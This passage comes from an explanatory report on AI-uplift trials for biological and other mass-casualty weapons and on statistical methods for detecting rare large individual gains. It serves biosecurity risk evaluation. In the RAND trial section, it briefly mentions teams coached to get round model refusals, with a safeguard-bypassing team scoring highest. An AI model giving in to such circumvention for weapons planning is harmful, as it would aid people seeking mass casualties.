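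The forecasters also estimated the probability that a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do a trillion dollars of damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median rose to 0.7%. The forecasters treated the success rate of a group of novices as evidence about catastrophe, which is reasonable if the danger comes from many people gaining a little. A forecaster worried about one exceptional person in a thousand had much less reason to change their mind, because the 77 people in the AI arm probably did not include such a person.

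### How far the result extends

Hong and colleagues list several reasons to interpret their findings cautiously. The trial was easier than a real project in that they provided a working laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to find, and simplified some of the tasks, particularly the DNA work. It was also harder in some ways, because volunteers could not study at home, ask anyone for advice or continue after eight weeks, as a determined person could.

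The results for individual tasks need extra caution because volunteers chose which task to work on, the researchers released the tasks at different times, and only people who had succeeded at cell culture could try to produce the virus. If AI helped more people succeed at cell culture, more people in the AI arm would have been able to try producing the virus, even if AI didn't help with that task itself. The AI arm's higher success rate at producing the virus, 18% against 12%, might therefore partly reflect the earlier task.

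The researchers say the result may not be an appropriate estimate of "worst-case frontier risk" because newer models make fewer mistakes, novices will become better at using them, and other people may build easier tools on top of them, including tools that automate laboratory work. They also suggest that the trial may underestimate what novices who are more proficient with AI could achieve. All of these would tend to raise the average. But even with the models and users of 2025, the average would not be a worst case, because it would include everyone who gained nothing.

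The volunteers were not a random sample of novices. The 127 who took a test of non-verbal reasoning scored about 115 on average, one standard deviation above the average for the general population. This might make them better than most novices at spotting an AI's mistakes or at managing without AI, and it is hard to say which effect would matter more.

According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Righetti thinks we should not dismiss the fact that any novices completed the work. Nine people with almost no laboratory experience did so in eight weeks, which suggests that the practical barriers are lower than some biologists believe. However, five of the nine had no AI, so this is evidence of how hard the tasks are, not of uplift. It also doesn't show that novices could build a virus from scratch, because the nine did the tasks separately and with materials the researchers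 provided.

### Unequal use and wrong advice

Everyone in the AI arm had the same access, but they used it very differently. Over the eight weeks, volunteers' use ranged from almost none to 1.4 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Two in five never uploaded a photograph, although that is an obvious way to ask the AI whether a dish of cells looks healthy. The average gain in the AI arm therefore combines results from heavy users and people who hardly used the models. Heavier users were not significantly more successful at cell culture, but the estimate was too imprecise to exclude a substantial advantage. Joe Torres, the trial's other senior author, told Hindustan Times that the field still lacks good data on whether AI helps experts with laboratory experience or "AI power users" more.

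One explanation for the disappointing results is that volunteers lacked tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire through practice and cannot easily put into words. Volunteers in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, which fits this explanation because videos can show careful handling. Another explanation is that the models gave wrong answers. For the DNA task, volunteers with AI access requested their first materials sooner than those in the internet-only arm, but requested the correct materials at about the same rate. Torres said that the models often quickly produced plausible but wrong answers.

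In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), researchers at SecureBio and RAND, an American think-tank, examined this possibility by analysing the volunteers' transcripts. They report that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. In the DNA task, for example, a 2025 model might recommend both the wrong materials and the wrong method. Better models could raise novices' success rates if bad advice was a large part of the problem, but would change little if a lack of practical skill held the novices back.

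Wrong advice could also make gains more unequal, because people who don't notice a mistake may lose a week on a doomed experiment instead of asking again. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a professor at George Mason University who has studied Cold War weapons programmes, told Hindustan Times that people who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. If she is right, the people who gained most from 2025 models were probably those who knew enough to catch the mistakes but not enough to do the work alone, and a trial restricted to novices would include few of them. This is conjecture, and transcripts cannot confirm it because they don't show who would have failed without the AI.

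### The case for studying how AI helps

A much smaller experiment led its researchers to give up on comparing success rates. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no experience of laboratory biology. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. The task took about three days and involved getting bacteria to take up a gene and make a harmless protein.

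On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would appear about 26% of the time. Volunteers who failed could try again, and four of the five people with AI eventually succeeded. The final figure for the internet-only group is unclear, because the paper reports three of five but describes only one additional success, which would make two. Staff also helped people who got stuck, which probably made the two groups' results more alike.

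Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that formal hypothesis testing doesn't make sense for this kind of study. They argue that people vary too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and that the outcomes are too hard to measure. They would rather collect detailed observations of how an AI model helps or fails at each stage. For example, they observed that an earlier version of ChatGPT that could handle sound and video kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to avoid this, but some volunteers found its answers so long that reading them slowed the work down. They also recommend dividing the work into segments that a person can attempt even after failing an earlier one, so that researchers can see where AI makes a difference.

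Random assignment deals with differences between people, so those differences alone are not a good reason to abandon statistical tests. The argument for abandoning them is stronger when the aim is to find out whether a large gain is possible at all. If one volunteer gets past an obstacle that stopped everyone else, and there is a record of exactly what the AI told her, her case might teach researchers more about rare large gains than the average of 150 people. But nobody can be sure she wouldn't have found the answer on the internet.

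They also recommend tasks that almost nobody in the internet-only arm can complete, because otherwise the control group's successes hide any uplift. If nobody in a large internet-only arm can complete a task, even a few successes in the AI arm are hard to attribute to ordinary ability. The Los Alamos task was too easy by this standard. The tasks in the trial by Hong and colleagues were hard, but five people still finished them without AI, so it is almost impossible to tell whether AI made the difference for any one of the four who finished with it.

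### Newer models

The models in the 2025 trial are now more than a year old. According to Hindustan Times, four new frontier models with better biological abilities appeared in the six months it took to publish the results. Torres said the new models seemed less likely to invent plausible but wrong genetic sequences. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the accuracy of models' advice rose between mid-2025 and 2026, and that a 2026 model could recommend the correct materials and method for the DNA task, where an older one had got both wrong. The AI arm did worse than the internet-only arm on this task, so the models have improved where the trial suggests bad advice did the most damage.

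Better advice does not guarantee better laboratory work, because novices would still have to ask the right questions and carry out the steps by hand. Correcting one mistake might only bring them to the next obstacle. After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters expected little change. Their median prediction was that 7% of the AI arm would finish if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. They made those predictions before the transcript analysis appeared, and most of them had expected too much from the first trial. Torres's group planned a follow-up trial for later in 2026.

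## What do planning and computer-based trials show about their best performers?

Laboratory trials are slow and expensive, so many researchers instead ask volunteers to write a plan for an attack or answer hard biology questions on a computer. Both are proxy outcomes, because nobody carries out the plan. But scores can reveal more about the best performers than a yes-or-no result. In the laboratory trial of 153 novices, everyone who finished counted the same, whereas a score out of 100 could show that one person was far ahead of the rest. Readers can only learn this if researchers publish more than the average, and they often don't.

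### Two early trials of attack planning

RAND ran one of the first trials, using language models from summer 2023. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes how 15 teams of three researchers played attackers. Four teams had only the internet, and 11 also had one of two unnamed models. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan for one of four scenarios. All the teams received advice on using the models, including how to get round refusals.

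Eight experts scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (no discernible flaws), once for its biology and once for its practical operation. The researchers combined the two scores by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product. A plan that scored 9 for biology and 1 for operation would have a combined score of 3, where an ordinary average would give 5. The lower score is appropriate because an attack that nobody could carry out would fail even if its biology were excellent.

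Mouton and colleagues found no significant difference between plans written with and without AI. AI CERTs, a certification company, reports that the AI teams scored an average of 0.22 points lower than the internet-only teams (P = 0.64). Teams with one model scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored 0.56 points lower. According to DailyAI, no team produced a plan that would have worked.

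AI CERTs reports that the highest score went to a team with AI whose members specialised in getting around models' safeguards. They were very experienced with language models but had no background in biology or operations. This result would be consistent with the model doing nothing for most teams but helping this one a lot because its members knew how to use it.

However, the evidence for that explanation is weak. Because 11 of the 15 teams had AI, the best plan would come from an AI team 73% of the time even if AI made no difference. The researchers formed only one team of this kind and gave it a model, so there was no similar internet-only team to compare it with. Mouton and colleagues think differences in the members' backgrounds, skills and approach probably affected the scores much more than access to AI did. We also can't tell from a team's score whether one member gained a great deal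 while the other two gained nothing.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial that tested 100 people individually. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and the other fifty were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone answered five questions, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and experts who didn't know who had used GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10.

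GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, and neither gain was statistically significant. Completeness scores rose by 0.82 and 0.41, respectively. The biologists seemed to gain more, but this might be because they used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing, and not because of their knowledge. Their average accuracy gain would also have been 0.88 if GPT-4 had raised one biologist in five by 4.4 points and left the others' scores unchanged.

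OpenAI adjusted its analysis for multiple comparisons. Researchers who test many outcomes will probably find a few "significant" differences by chance, and a Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the usual P value threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. OpenAI's trial had five measures, five questions and two groups of participants, so correcting for all 50 possible comparisons would lower the threshold to 0.001. With 25 people in each arm, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out the scores are) at the usual threshold, but the difference would have to be about 1.2 standard deviations at the stricter one.

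The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticised the correction in 2024. A Bonferroni correction is too severe when the outcomes are closely related, and someone who writes an accurate answer will usually write a fairly complete one too. The criticism is a good one, particularly for a trial that OpenAI presented as an early warning. OpenAI acknowledged that the trial could detect only very large effects and warned against relying solely on statistical significance. A gentler correction would have made the test of the average more sensitive, but it would not have shown whether a few people gained most of the benefit.

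OpenAI also looked at the top of the distribution by counting how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 on each question. A result above a threshold that researchers fixed in advance is called an exceedance. More people reached 8 with GPT-4 than without it on almost every question, but none of the differences was significant. This is unsurprising with groups of 25, because if GPT-4 raised one person in 25 to that score, the expected difference between the groups would be one person, which no test could distinguish from chance. The count also includes both an expert who rises from 7 to 8 and a student who rises from 2 to 8 without distinguishing them, though only the student is a high-gain individual.

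Under the scoring rule, participants who missed an early step received no points for the later steps that depended on it, so a model that supplied one missing fact could raise a score by several points. But the participants may not have tried as hard as a real attacker would. They had five hours, and the median participant finished in about three.

### Novices against eight biology tests

Newer models produced much larger average gains. Zhang reports a study by the data company Scale AI and SecureBio in which 57 novices took eight tests related to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest task. Novices who could use several models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

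The interval is for an odds ratio, and the 4.16 figure appears to be one too. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so novices with AI gave about three and a half times as many correct answers. That is still a very large effect, but it varied widely between tests.

| Task | Average score, internet only | Average score with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 5.1% | 27.7% |
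| Questions on working with human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| A biology coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| A harder biology coding task | 0% | 0% |
| A long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% |

On the first two tests in the table, novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet and who averaged 22.2% and 31.0%. The comparison favors the novices, who had up to an hour and a half for each question while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes. On a test of molecular biology, the experts still scored higher than the novices with AI, at 32.5% against 25.3%.

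The long design task was the only one of the eight tests on which the AI arm did no better on average. Scale AI's explanation is that everyone received a key scientific paper, so novices without AI didn't have to find it. This is plausible, because finding and summarising information is a large part of what the models do for novices. The AI arm did better on one of the task's six parts and worse on three others. The researchers also accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions, which makes the result harder to interpret. Still, this was the task most like a long project, so the result is a reason not to assume that the gains on short questions would carry over to long projects.

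The study had 57 participants, but only some of them took each test, so it provides limited evidence about exceptional people. Ten people without a scientific background answered the questions on six of the eight tests over two months. The other 47, who had scientific or technical training and could program, took the coding and design tasks, usually one each, with about 15 people on a task. So the best performer on the virology questions was the best of ten. If one novice in 100 could do extraordinary things with AI, a group of ten would have about a 90% chance of including no one like that.

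The group of ten is more informative than any of the other planning trials in one respect. Its members alternated between working with and without AI on different questions, so researchers could compare each person's accuracy under the two conditions. But Zhang gives no figure for how much the gain varied between people. A chart shows the average for the top half of performers beside the average for everyone. Half of a group is much too broad to represent the tail, and the top half of the AI arm may include people who would have done well anyway.

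The models' own scores are indirect evidence that the average for novices with AI in this study understates what someone who used the models well could do. Working alone, the best model scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test, almost twice the novices' average. On another set of laboratory questions, it scored 60.5%, while the novices averaged 42.2%. A novice who copied the best model's answers would therefore have beaten the average novice by a wide margin. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also reported in 2025 that models had surpassed PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work.

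That person would have to know which model to trust. About half of the participants with AI expressed uncertainty when the models gave different answers, and 83% tried to verify what the models told them. Zhang found that novices who deferred more to the models did better, but deferring is risky in the laboratory, where volunteers in the trial by Hong and colleagues lost time on plausible but wrong advice. Participants were also overconfident. Those who said they were 100% confident were right about 45% of the time with AI and 35% without it.

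Novices with AI outscored the best model on one test, 27.8% to 21.1%. The test, Humanity's Last Exam, has very hard questions from many subjects. The result might mean that people can improve a model's work on open-ended problems. But some participants found questions from the test online, and the researchers stopped collecting results for it early.

### Four verdicts from one trial

Amazon's trial was much larger. Gupta and colleagues report that 527 non-experts each wrote a plan for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. (Their group sizes for the four domains add up to 531.) Some had only the internet, and some had an unreleased Amazon model from the start. Others wrote a plan without the model in a six-hour session and then spent four hours revising it with the model. Two expert panels, one judging the science and the other the practical operation, scored the plans without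 knowing which had involved AI.

The researchers then applied several criteria, which treat the best plans very differently. One criterion tests the typical plan. Uplift counted as "material" only if the model raised at least one type of score by a significant amount and by at least 10% of the scale, both for people who started with the model and for people who used it to revise a plan. The researchers judged significance with rank tests, which depend on the order of the results and largely ignore how far apart they are. For people who started with the model, the test ranked all the plans from worst to best and checked whether those written with AI tended to rank higher. The best plan in the trial has the same rank whether it is slightly better than the next or far better, so a few extraordinary plans would barely affect the result.

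The criterion for expert-level instruction comes much closer to measuring the top of the distribution. The model met it if experts judged the guidance in at least 10% of the plans written with AI to be as good as a specialist with a doctorate would give. The reliability criterion uses averages again. The panels estimated each plan's chance of delivering the weapon and of causing mass casualties, and the researchers compared the average estimates with how often real plots had got that far.

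| Domain | Material uplift | Expert-level plans (threshold 10%) | Average chance of delivery (threshold) | Average chance of mass casualties (threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% (17%) | Not assessed |

For the nuclear plans, delivery meant stealing the material and smuggling it abroad. Gupta and colleagues concluded that a model provided uplift only if it met all the criteria, so only the radiological domain qualified. All four domains would have qualified on the expert-level criterion alone, and the chemical and radiological domains would have qualified on the chance of mass casualties alone. In response to the radiological result, Amazon trained the model on the weaknesses found and updated its content filters. When the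 tests were repeated, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

The verdict also depends on the thresholds. The threshold for delivering a radiological weapon is only 7%, because three of 42 known plots led to the use of a radiological agent. The chemical threshold is 55%, because 214 of 387 plots led to the use of a chemical agent. If the radiological threshold had applied to every domain, the chemical and nuclear plans would also have passed. Historical rates are a questionable standard, because they describe plots by people determined enough to attract the authorities' attention, while the volunteers were writing plans in a day.

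The biological verdict also depends on which panel's estimate is used. The scientific panel put the average chance of mass casualties at 2.6%, while the operational panel put it at 19.6%. The researchers used the lower figure, which is below the 4% threshold, but the average of the two would have been well above it. Their choice is understandable because an attack needs both the science and the operation to work. But each panel was supposed to estimate the chance that the whole plan would succeed, so a sevenfold disagreement suggests that at least one of them was badly wrong.

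In the biological domain, about 18 of the 94 plans written with AI reached expert level, even though the model didn't produce material uplift. This seems to be the pattern that worries people, where the average barely improves but a minority do very well. However, the experts rated only the plans written with AI on this scale, so it's unknown how many of the internet-only plans would have reached expert level. The result shows that some non-experts wrote expert-level plans with the model, but not that they needed it to do so. To measure uplift this way, researchers would have to count the expert-level plans in both arms.

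Gupta and colleagues don't publish the spread of the scores or the score of the best plan. These omissions matter most for the estimated chances of success. An average chance of 7% across 94 biological plans could mean that each plan had a 7% chance, or that about seven would almost certainly work and the rest would almost certainly fail. The company would want to know which, because in the second case it could study the conversations behind those seven to find out what the model had contributed.

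The trial's entry rules may also have excluded some of the people the model would help most. In the biological domain, volunteers needed at least one relevant college-level course but could not have a degree in biology or a related subject. The researchers reasoned that more skilled people could already plan an attack without the model, so including them would make existing ability look like uplift. Random assignment already prevents that confusion. The stronger reason for the rule is that the companies' thresholds concern non-experts. But a trial designed this way can't show whether a model would make a competent biologist dangerous.

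### Anthropic's best plans

Anthropic has run repeated small trials of this kind and publishes the results in system cards, the reports that accompany its new models. Gupta and colleagues list a 2024 trial of Claude 3 that divided 30 people into three arms and found no significant uplift. In a 2025 trial with eight to ten people in each arm, people with Claude Opus 4 scored on average 2.53 times as high as people with only the internet, and people with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. According to Zhang, trials like this contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

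A large ratio of average scores gives some information about how many people gained, even though a ratio from so few people seems a poor guide to how unequal their gains were. Suppose that the internet-only arm averaged 20 points out of 100 and that the AI arm had nine people. A ratio of 2.53 would put the AI arm's average at about 51, a total gain of roughly 275 points. No one can gain more than 100, so at least three of the nine must have gained if the arms were otherwise alike. An average gain of 3 points could come entirely from one person who gained 27. The larger the average effect on a scale with a maximum, the less likely it is that just one or two people are responsible for it. But groups of nine may not be otherwise alike, because random assignment could easily put two or three of the more capable people in the same arm.

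Anthropic has since tested people with more training. In its trial of Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with doctorates scored 1.97 times as high on a virology task with the model as with the internet alone. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) reports a trial with 33 participants, also at PhD level. On a scale from 0 to 1, those with AI averaged 0.64 and those without it averaged 0.37, a statistically significant difference. These trials suggest that people who already know some biology can gain a good deal from newer models, at least when writing plans, which is a reason to doubt Amazon's decision to exclude them.

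Experts judged that even the best plans in Anthropic's Mythos Preview trial were not fully viable. In March 2025, the company reported a similar result from an earlier trial with novices, in which the highest-scoring plan contained critical mistakes that would have caused it to fail. If the concern is that a few people might gain a great deal, a result for the single best plan is more useful than an average, and researchers can easily include it.

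How reassuring this result is depends on how many people took part. Even if all 33 had used the model and none had produced a viable plan, the true rate of viable plans could be as high as about 9%, the highest rate at which 33 failures in a row would still happen one time in 20. Fewer than 33 used the model, so the limit is higher. The experts judged what each participant had written by the end of the trial, so a plan with one critical mistake counts as a failure. But someone who could test that plan and ask the model what went wrong may be a few weeks' work away from success.

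## Can a trial show how much any one person gained?

The best performer in an AI arm may not be the person who gained most. She may have been the most capable volunteer, who would have done nearly as well with the internet alone, while someone with a middling score might have made no progress without the model. An ordinary trial doesn't let researchers tell these cases apart, because each volunteer is tested under only one condition. Researchers learn the spread of scores with and without AI, but not what any one volunteer would have scored in the other arm.

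Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives the example of a company that tests two versions of a website and finds that half the users shown each version click. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have won over the half who wouldn't have clicked before and driven away the half who would. The company would record the same data in both cases, however many users it tested. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would settle its value. The average treatment effect is identifiable in a randomised trial, but the share of people who gained usually isn't.

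### Limits on the share who need the AI

Although researchers can't measure that share, they can put limits on it. For a yes-or-no outcome such as end-to-end success, there are only four kinds of people. Let $a$ be the share who would succeed only with AI, $b$ the share who would succeed only without it, $c$ the share who would succeed either way, and $d$ the share who would fail either way. The success rates in the two arms are then

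$$p_1 = a + c, \qquad p_0 = b + c$$

The four shares add up to 1, so there are three equations for four unknowns. Subtracting one success rate from the other gives $a - b = p_1 - p_0$. Since $b$ can't be negative, $a$ must be at least $p_1 - p_0$, and it can't be below zero either. For the upper limit, everyone in group $a$ succeeds with AI, so $a$ can't exceed $p_1$. Everyone in group $a$ also fails without AI, so $a$ can't exceed $1 - p_0$. Therefore

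$$\max(0,\; p_1 - p_0) \;\le\; a \;\le\; \min(p_1,\; 1 - p_0)$$

Kallus derives the equivalent limits for people whom a change harms, and proves that the success rates alone can't narrow them. The table gives these limits for the eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, treating its success rates as exact.

| Outcome | Success with AI | Success without AI | Would succeed only with AI | Would succeed only without AI |
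|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0 to 5.2% | 1.4% to 6.6% |
| Growing human cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 13.6% to 44.7% | 0 to 31.2% |

In cell culture, at most 45% of novices could have succeeded because of AI, and in that case another 31% would have failed because of it. It seems unlikely that AI harmed nearly a third of them, but the success rates can't rule it out.

The upper limit for the core tasks is more useful. If about 5% of novices succeed with AI, no more than about 5% can have needed it to succeed. However, the observed rate of 5.2% comes from four successful participants, and the data are compatible with a true success rate of about 13%. The limit is also far too high to rule out enormous gains for one person in a thousand.

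If nobody can succeed without AI, $p_0$ is zero, both limits equal $p_1$, and everyone who succeeds with AI succeeds because of it. This supports the advice of Romero-Severson and colleagues to choose tasks that are nearly impossible without AI. But researchers would still have to establish that the true rate of success without AI is zero. If none of 76 people succeeded without AI, that rate could be as high as 3.9%.

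Researchers can also narrow the limits by assuming that AI never turns a success into a failure. Then $b$ is zero and $a$ is exactly the difference between the success rates, or 13.6% for cell culture. But the models' wrong advice could well have made someone fail who would have succeeded without it.

A safer way to narrow the limits is to use information about the volunteers. Suppose half of the volunteers in each arm succeed, so $a$ could be anywhere from 0 to 50%. A skills test before the trial divides them into a stronger half, 90% of whom succeed in either arm, and a weaker half, 10% of whom succeed in either arm. In each half, $a$ can't exceed 10%, so it can't exceed 10% overall. This method needs traits that predict success, which are not always easy to find. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, a test of non-verbal reasoning predicted success at cell culture, but previous experience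 of biology did not.

### Percentiles of scores and percentiles of gains

Scores contain more information than a yes or no, and a natural way to look for large gains is to compare the high end of the scores in the two arms. If the 95th percentile, the score that 95% of people do not exceed, is 70 in the internet-only arm and 85 in the AI arm, the difference is 15 points. Statisticians call this difference a quantile effect, and it compares two groups of people. It does not show that the people who gained most gained about 15 points, because the best performers with AI may not be the people who would have been the best without it.

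Suppose we could see both scores for five volunteers.

| Volunteer | Score without AI | Score with AI | Individual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 50 | +40 |
| B | 20 | 10 | −10 |
| C | 30 | 20 | −10 |
| D | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| E | 50 | 40 | −10 |

The same five scores appear in both columns, so the average and every percentile are the same with and without AI, even though Volunteer A went from the worst score to the best.

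Kallus (2022), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, makes the same point with bell-shaped distributions. Suppose scores in both arms have the same average and a standard deviation of 15 points. The spread of individual gains then depends entirely on the correlation between people's scores with AI and their scores without it, and nobody observes that correlation.

| Correlation between a person's two scores | 95th percentile of individual gains | Share who gain more than 30 points |
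|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | None |
| 0.9 | 11 points | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.5 | 25 points | 2.3% |
| 0 | 35 points | 7.9% |

The arms look exactly alike in all four rows, and the difference between their 95th percentiles is always zero.

The difference between the 95th percentiles of scores with and without AI equals the 95th percentile of individual gains if two conditions hold. First, people must keep their rank, so that whoever would come fifth out of 100 without AI would also come fifth with it. The difference between the 95th percentiles is then the gain of the person at that rank. Second, gains must rise with rank, so that the strongest people gain most. But an AI model might help the weakest people most. If it raised the weakest volunteer's score from 10 to 40 and the strongest's from 90 to 92, everyone could keep their rank, but the largest gains would be at the bottom.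 *Identifying the Distribution of Treatment Effects under Support Restrictions* (2014) therefore describes the conditions as strong.

A person's rank may differ with and without AI, because working with a model takes different skills from searching the internet. The highest-scoring team in RAND's trial, for example, knew language models well but not biology. Luck also changes ranks, especially in laboratory work, where one contaminated dish can delay the work by a week. However, in the trial by Hong and colleagues, non-verbal reasoning predicted success at cell culture about equally well in both arms, as we would expect if the same people tended to do well with and without AI. This is weak evidence, because ranks could change a great deal even if one trait helped in both arms.

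### How far two sets of scores can go

Even without an assumption about ranks, researchers can put bounds on the share of people whose gain exceeds a given size. The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov raised the underlying question. *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) credits Makarov (1982) with the early solution and Fan and Park (2010) with bringing it into the study of treatment effects.

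The idea is simple. Suppose 12% of the AI arm score above 80, and only 5% of the internet-only arm score above 50. At most 5% of people could have scored above 50 without AI, so at least 7% must have gone from 50 or below to above 80. Those people gained more than 30 points, and nobody needs to know who they are. In general, for any score $y$ and any size of gain $\delta$,

$$P(Y(1) > y) - P(Y(0) > y - \delta) \;\le\; P(\text{gain} > \delta) \;\le\; P(Y(1) > y) + P(Y(0) < y - \delta)$$

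where $P$ stands for the share of people. The upper limit holds because someone who gains more than $\delta$ must either score above $y$ with AI or score below $y - \delta$ without it. Researchers try every value of $y$ and keep the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit.

Comparing the scores of a group with AI to those of a group without it could reveal a few people who gained a lot, if their scores were far above what almost anyone achieves without AI. The comparison fails when their scores fall among ordinary good scores. For example, suppose scores without AI average 50 with a standard deviation of 15, and AI raises the scores of 2% of people by 30 points, whatever their starting score, and does nothing for the rest. Even with unlimited volunteers, the trial would show only that the share of people gaining more than 20 points is between 0 and 52%.

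Real applications give similarly wide limits. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) uses the Fan and Park method to estimate that between 28% and 96% of borrowers benefited from a change in how they repaid their loans. In a study of smoking and birth weight, *Identifying the Distribution of Treatment Effects under Support Restrictions* puts the median effect for one group of women between 0 and 764 grams. Assuming that some combinations of outcomes never occur reduces the upper limit to 299 grams, but researchers need good reason to make that assumption.

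### Comparing the spread of the two arms

If everyone gained the same amount, the AI arm's scores would be higher but just as spread out. A difference in spread is therefore evidence that gains vary. Kallus gives the exact relationship, in which $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ are the standard deviations of scores with and without AI and $\rho$ is the unknown correlation between a person's two scores:

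$$\text{variance of gains} = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_0^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_0$$

Suppose the standard deviation of scores is 18 points in the AI arm and 15 in the internet-only arm. The standard deviation of gains must then be between 3 points, if people's scores with AI and with only the internet have a correlation of 1, and 33 points, if the correlation is −1. Heckman, Smith and Clements (1997) compared similar extremes using data from an American job-training programme, assuming either that people keep their ranks or that the ranks reverse. The lower limit is useful for showing that gains differ, but it gives little information about whether a few people gained a great deal or many gained a little more than others.

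Equal spreads in scores with and without the model don't prove that everyone gained the same amount, as Kallus's bell curves show. A model that mostly helped the weakest volunteers could make scores less spread out even though gains varied widely. For yes-or-no outcomes, the spread adds no information because the success rate determines it.

A rare high-gain group also changes the spread very little. If 2% of people gain 30 points, as in the example, the standard deviation would rise from 15 to about 15.6, or 4%. In a group of 50 people, the measured standard deviation typically differs from the true one by about 10% by chance.

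### Tests for a few large responses

Some statistical tests focus on the top of the distribution. *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (Caughey, Dafoe and colleagues, 2021) describes one that Rosenbaum (2007) proposed for detecting dramatic responses in a few people. Researchers take every possible group of, say, five volunteers from the whole trial and count the groups whose highest scorer came from the AI arm. With groups of two, this is almost the same as an ordinary rank test. Larger groups give more weight to the best scores. In a trial of 100 people, the top scorer counts about twice as much as the median scorer with groups of two, and about 18 times as much with groups of five.

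Researchers use the trial's random assignment to test whether the count is surprisingly high. If AI made no difference to anyone, each volunteer would have had the same score in the other arm, so a computer can reassign the volunteers thousands of times and work out how often chance alone produces a count at least as high as the real one. Critics have long complained that this hypothesis is uninteresting, since hardly anyone believes that a treatment affects nobody. Caughey and colleagues prove that, with suitable ways of comparing the arms, the same test is valid for the broader hypothesis that nobody gained, even if some people lost. Rejecting this broader hypothesis is evidence that at least one person in the trial gained.

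The method also extends to the size of the gain. Researchers subtract, say, 10 points from every score in the AI arm and run the test again. If the AI arm still does surprisingly well, they can reject the hypothesis that nobody gained more than 10 points. The highest number they can reject is a lower limit for the largest individual gain. They can also find lower limits for the second largest gain, the third largest and so on, by allowing the gains above each one to be any size.

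Caughey and colleagues apply this to data on benzene, a toxic chemical, by comparing 20 exposed people with 20 similar unexposed people. They are 90% confident that the largest individual effect on their measure of chromosome damage was at least 14.2 points. They are also confident that benzene would raise the measure by at least 5 points in at least nine of the 40 people, and would do some damage in at least 15 of them.

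Of the methods in this section, this one comes closest to finding people who gained a lot in an ordinary trial, and it works even if the average effect is zero or negative. But it gives only lower limits, so a developer couldn't use it to show that nobody gained more than a certain amount. It also doesn't show that large gains are rare. If everyone in the benzene study had had the same 20-point effect, the limits would still fall from the largest effect to the smaller ones, because the method makes more generous allowances at each step.

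A trial also can't show much about one remarkable person. If a volunteer in the AI arm writes by far the best plan of 100, the result isn't significant, however good the plan is, because chance alone would have put that volunteer in the AI arm half the time. The probability that the four best plans would all come from the AI arm by chance is 5.9%, and for the five best it is 2.8%. A single case can be convincing only with evidence from outside the trial, for example that nobody with the same background has ever managed the task without AI.

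### Predicting gains from people's traits

Another approach is to estimate each person's gain from traits such as education or experience. A model trained on the internet-only arm can predict how a member of the AI arm would have scored without AI, and the difference between the actual and predicted scores looks like that person's gain. Xiao, Hauser and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Uncovering individualised treatment effects for educational trials* to study an English trial in which schools taught children chess to improve their mathematics. The trial involved 100 schools and 4,009 pupils, and the average effect was only 0.01 standard deviations. They estimated that 36% of pupils eligible for free school meals gained at least that much, compared with 27% of other pupils.

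These percentages depend heavily on the model. The difference between a pupil's actual and predicted scores includes everything the prediction missed, such as a good night's sleep or a helpful parent, so some pupils would appear to gain even if chess had done nothing for anyone. Xiao and colleagues retrained their model on these differences, which should average out some of the noise, but they warn that other models could produce different distributions. Imai separates the error in such predictions into error in estimating the average gain of people with the same traits, which shrinks as the trial grows, and variation in gains among those people, which remains however large the trial is.

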